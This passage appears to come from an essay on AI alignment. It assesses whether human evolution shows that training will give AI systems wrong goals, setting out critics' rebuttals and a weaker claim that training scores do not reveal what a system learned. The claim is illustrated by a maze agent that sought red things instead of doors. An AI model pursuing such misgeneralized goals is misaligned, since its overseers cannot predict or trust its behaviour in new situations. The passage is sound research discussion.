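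One criticism is that evolution produces genomes, not individual minds. It would be extremely hard for a genome to make every adult, however they grew up, want something as abstract as spreading their genes. Evolution's failure to do this is therefore weak evidence about gradient descent, which shapes a network's weights directly and can give it abstract concepts. Pope adds that because each person learns afresh, ancient and modern people are more like networks that had different training than like one trained network in two environments.

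Other critics deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence greatly increased the number of humans, and that there are no ruins left by earlier species that became too clever to reproduce. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. If the comparison holds, this suggests that AI systems will be more likely to do what training selected them to do. These are fair points, but a large population today doesn't show that people want to maximize their fitness, and most people clearly don't.

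Defenders of the argument can retreat to a weaker claim. We can't tell from a good training score how a system achieved it, so we can't be confident what it will do in new circumstances. This is correct, and human evolution illustrates it, but the claim doesn't depend on evolution. The maze program that learned to seek red things instead of doors illustrates it just as well. The stronger claim, that training will usually produce badly wrong goals, needs evidence from trained networks.
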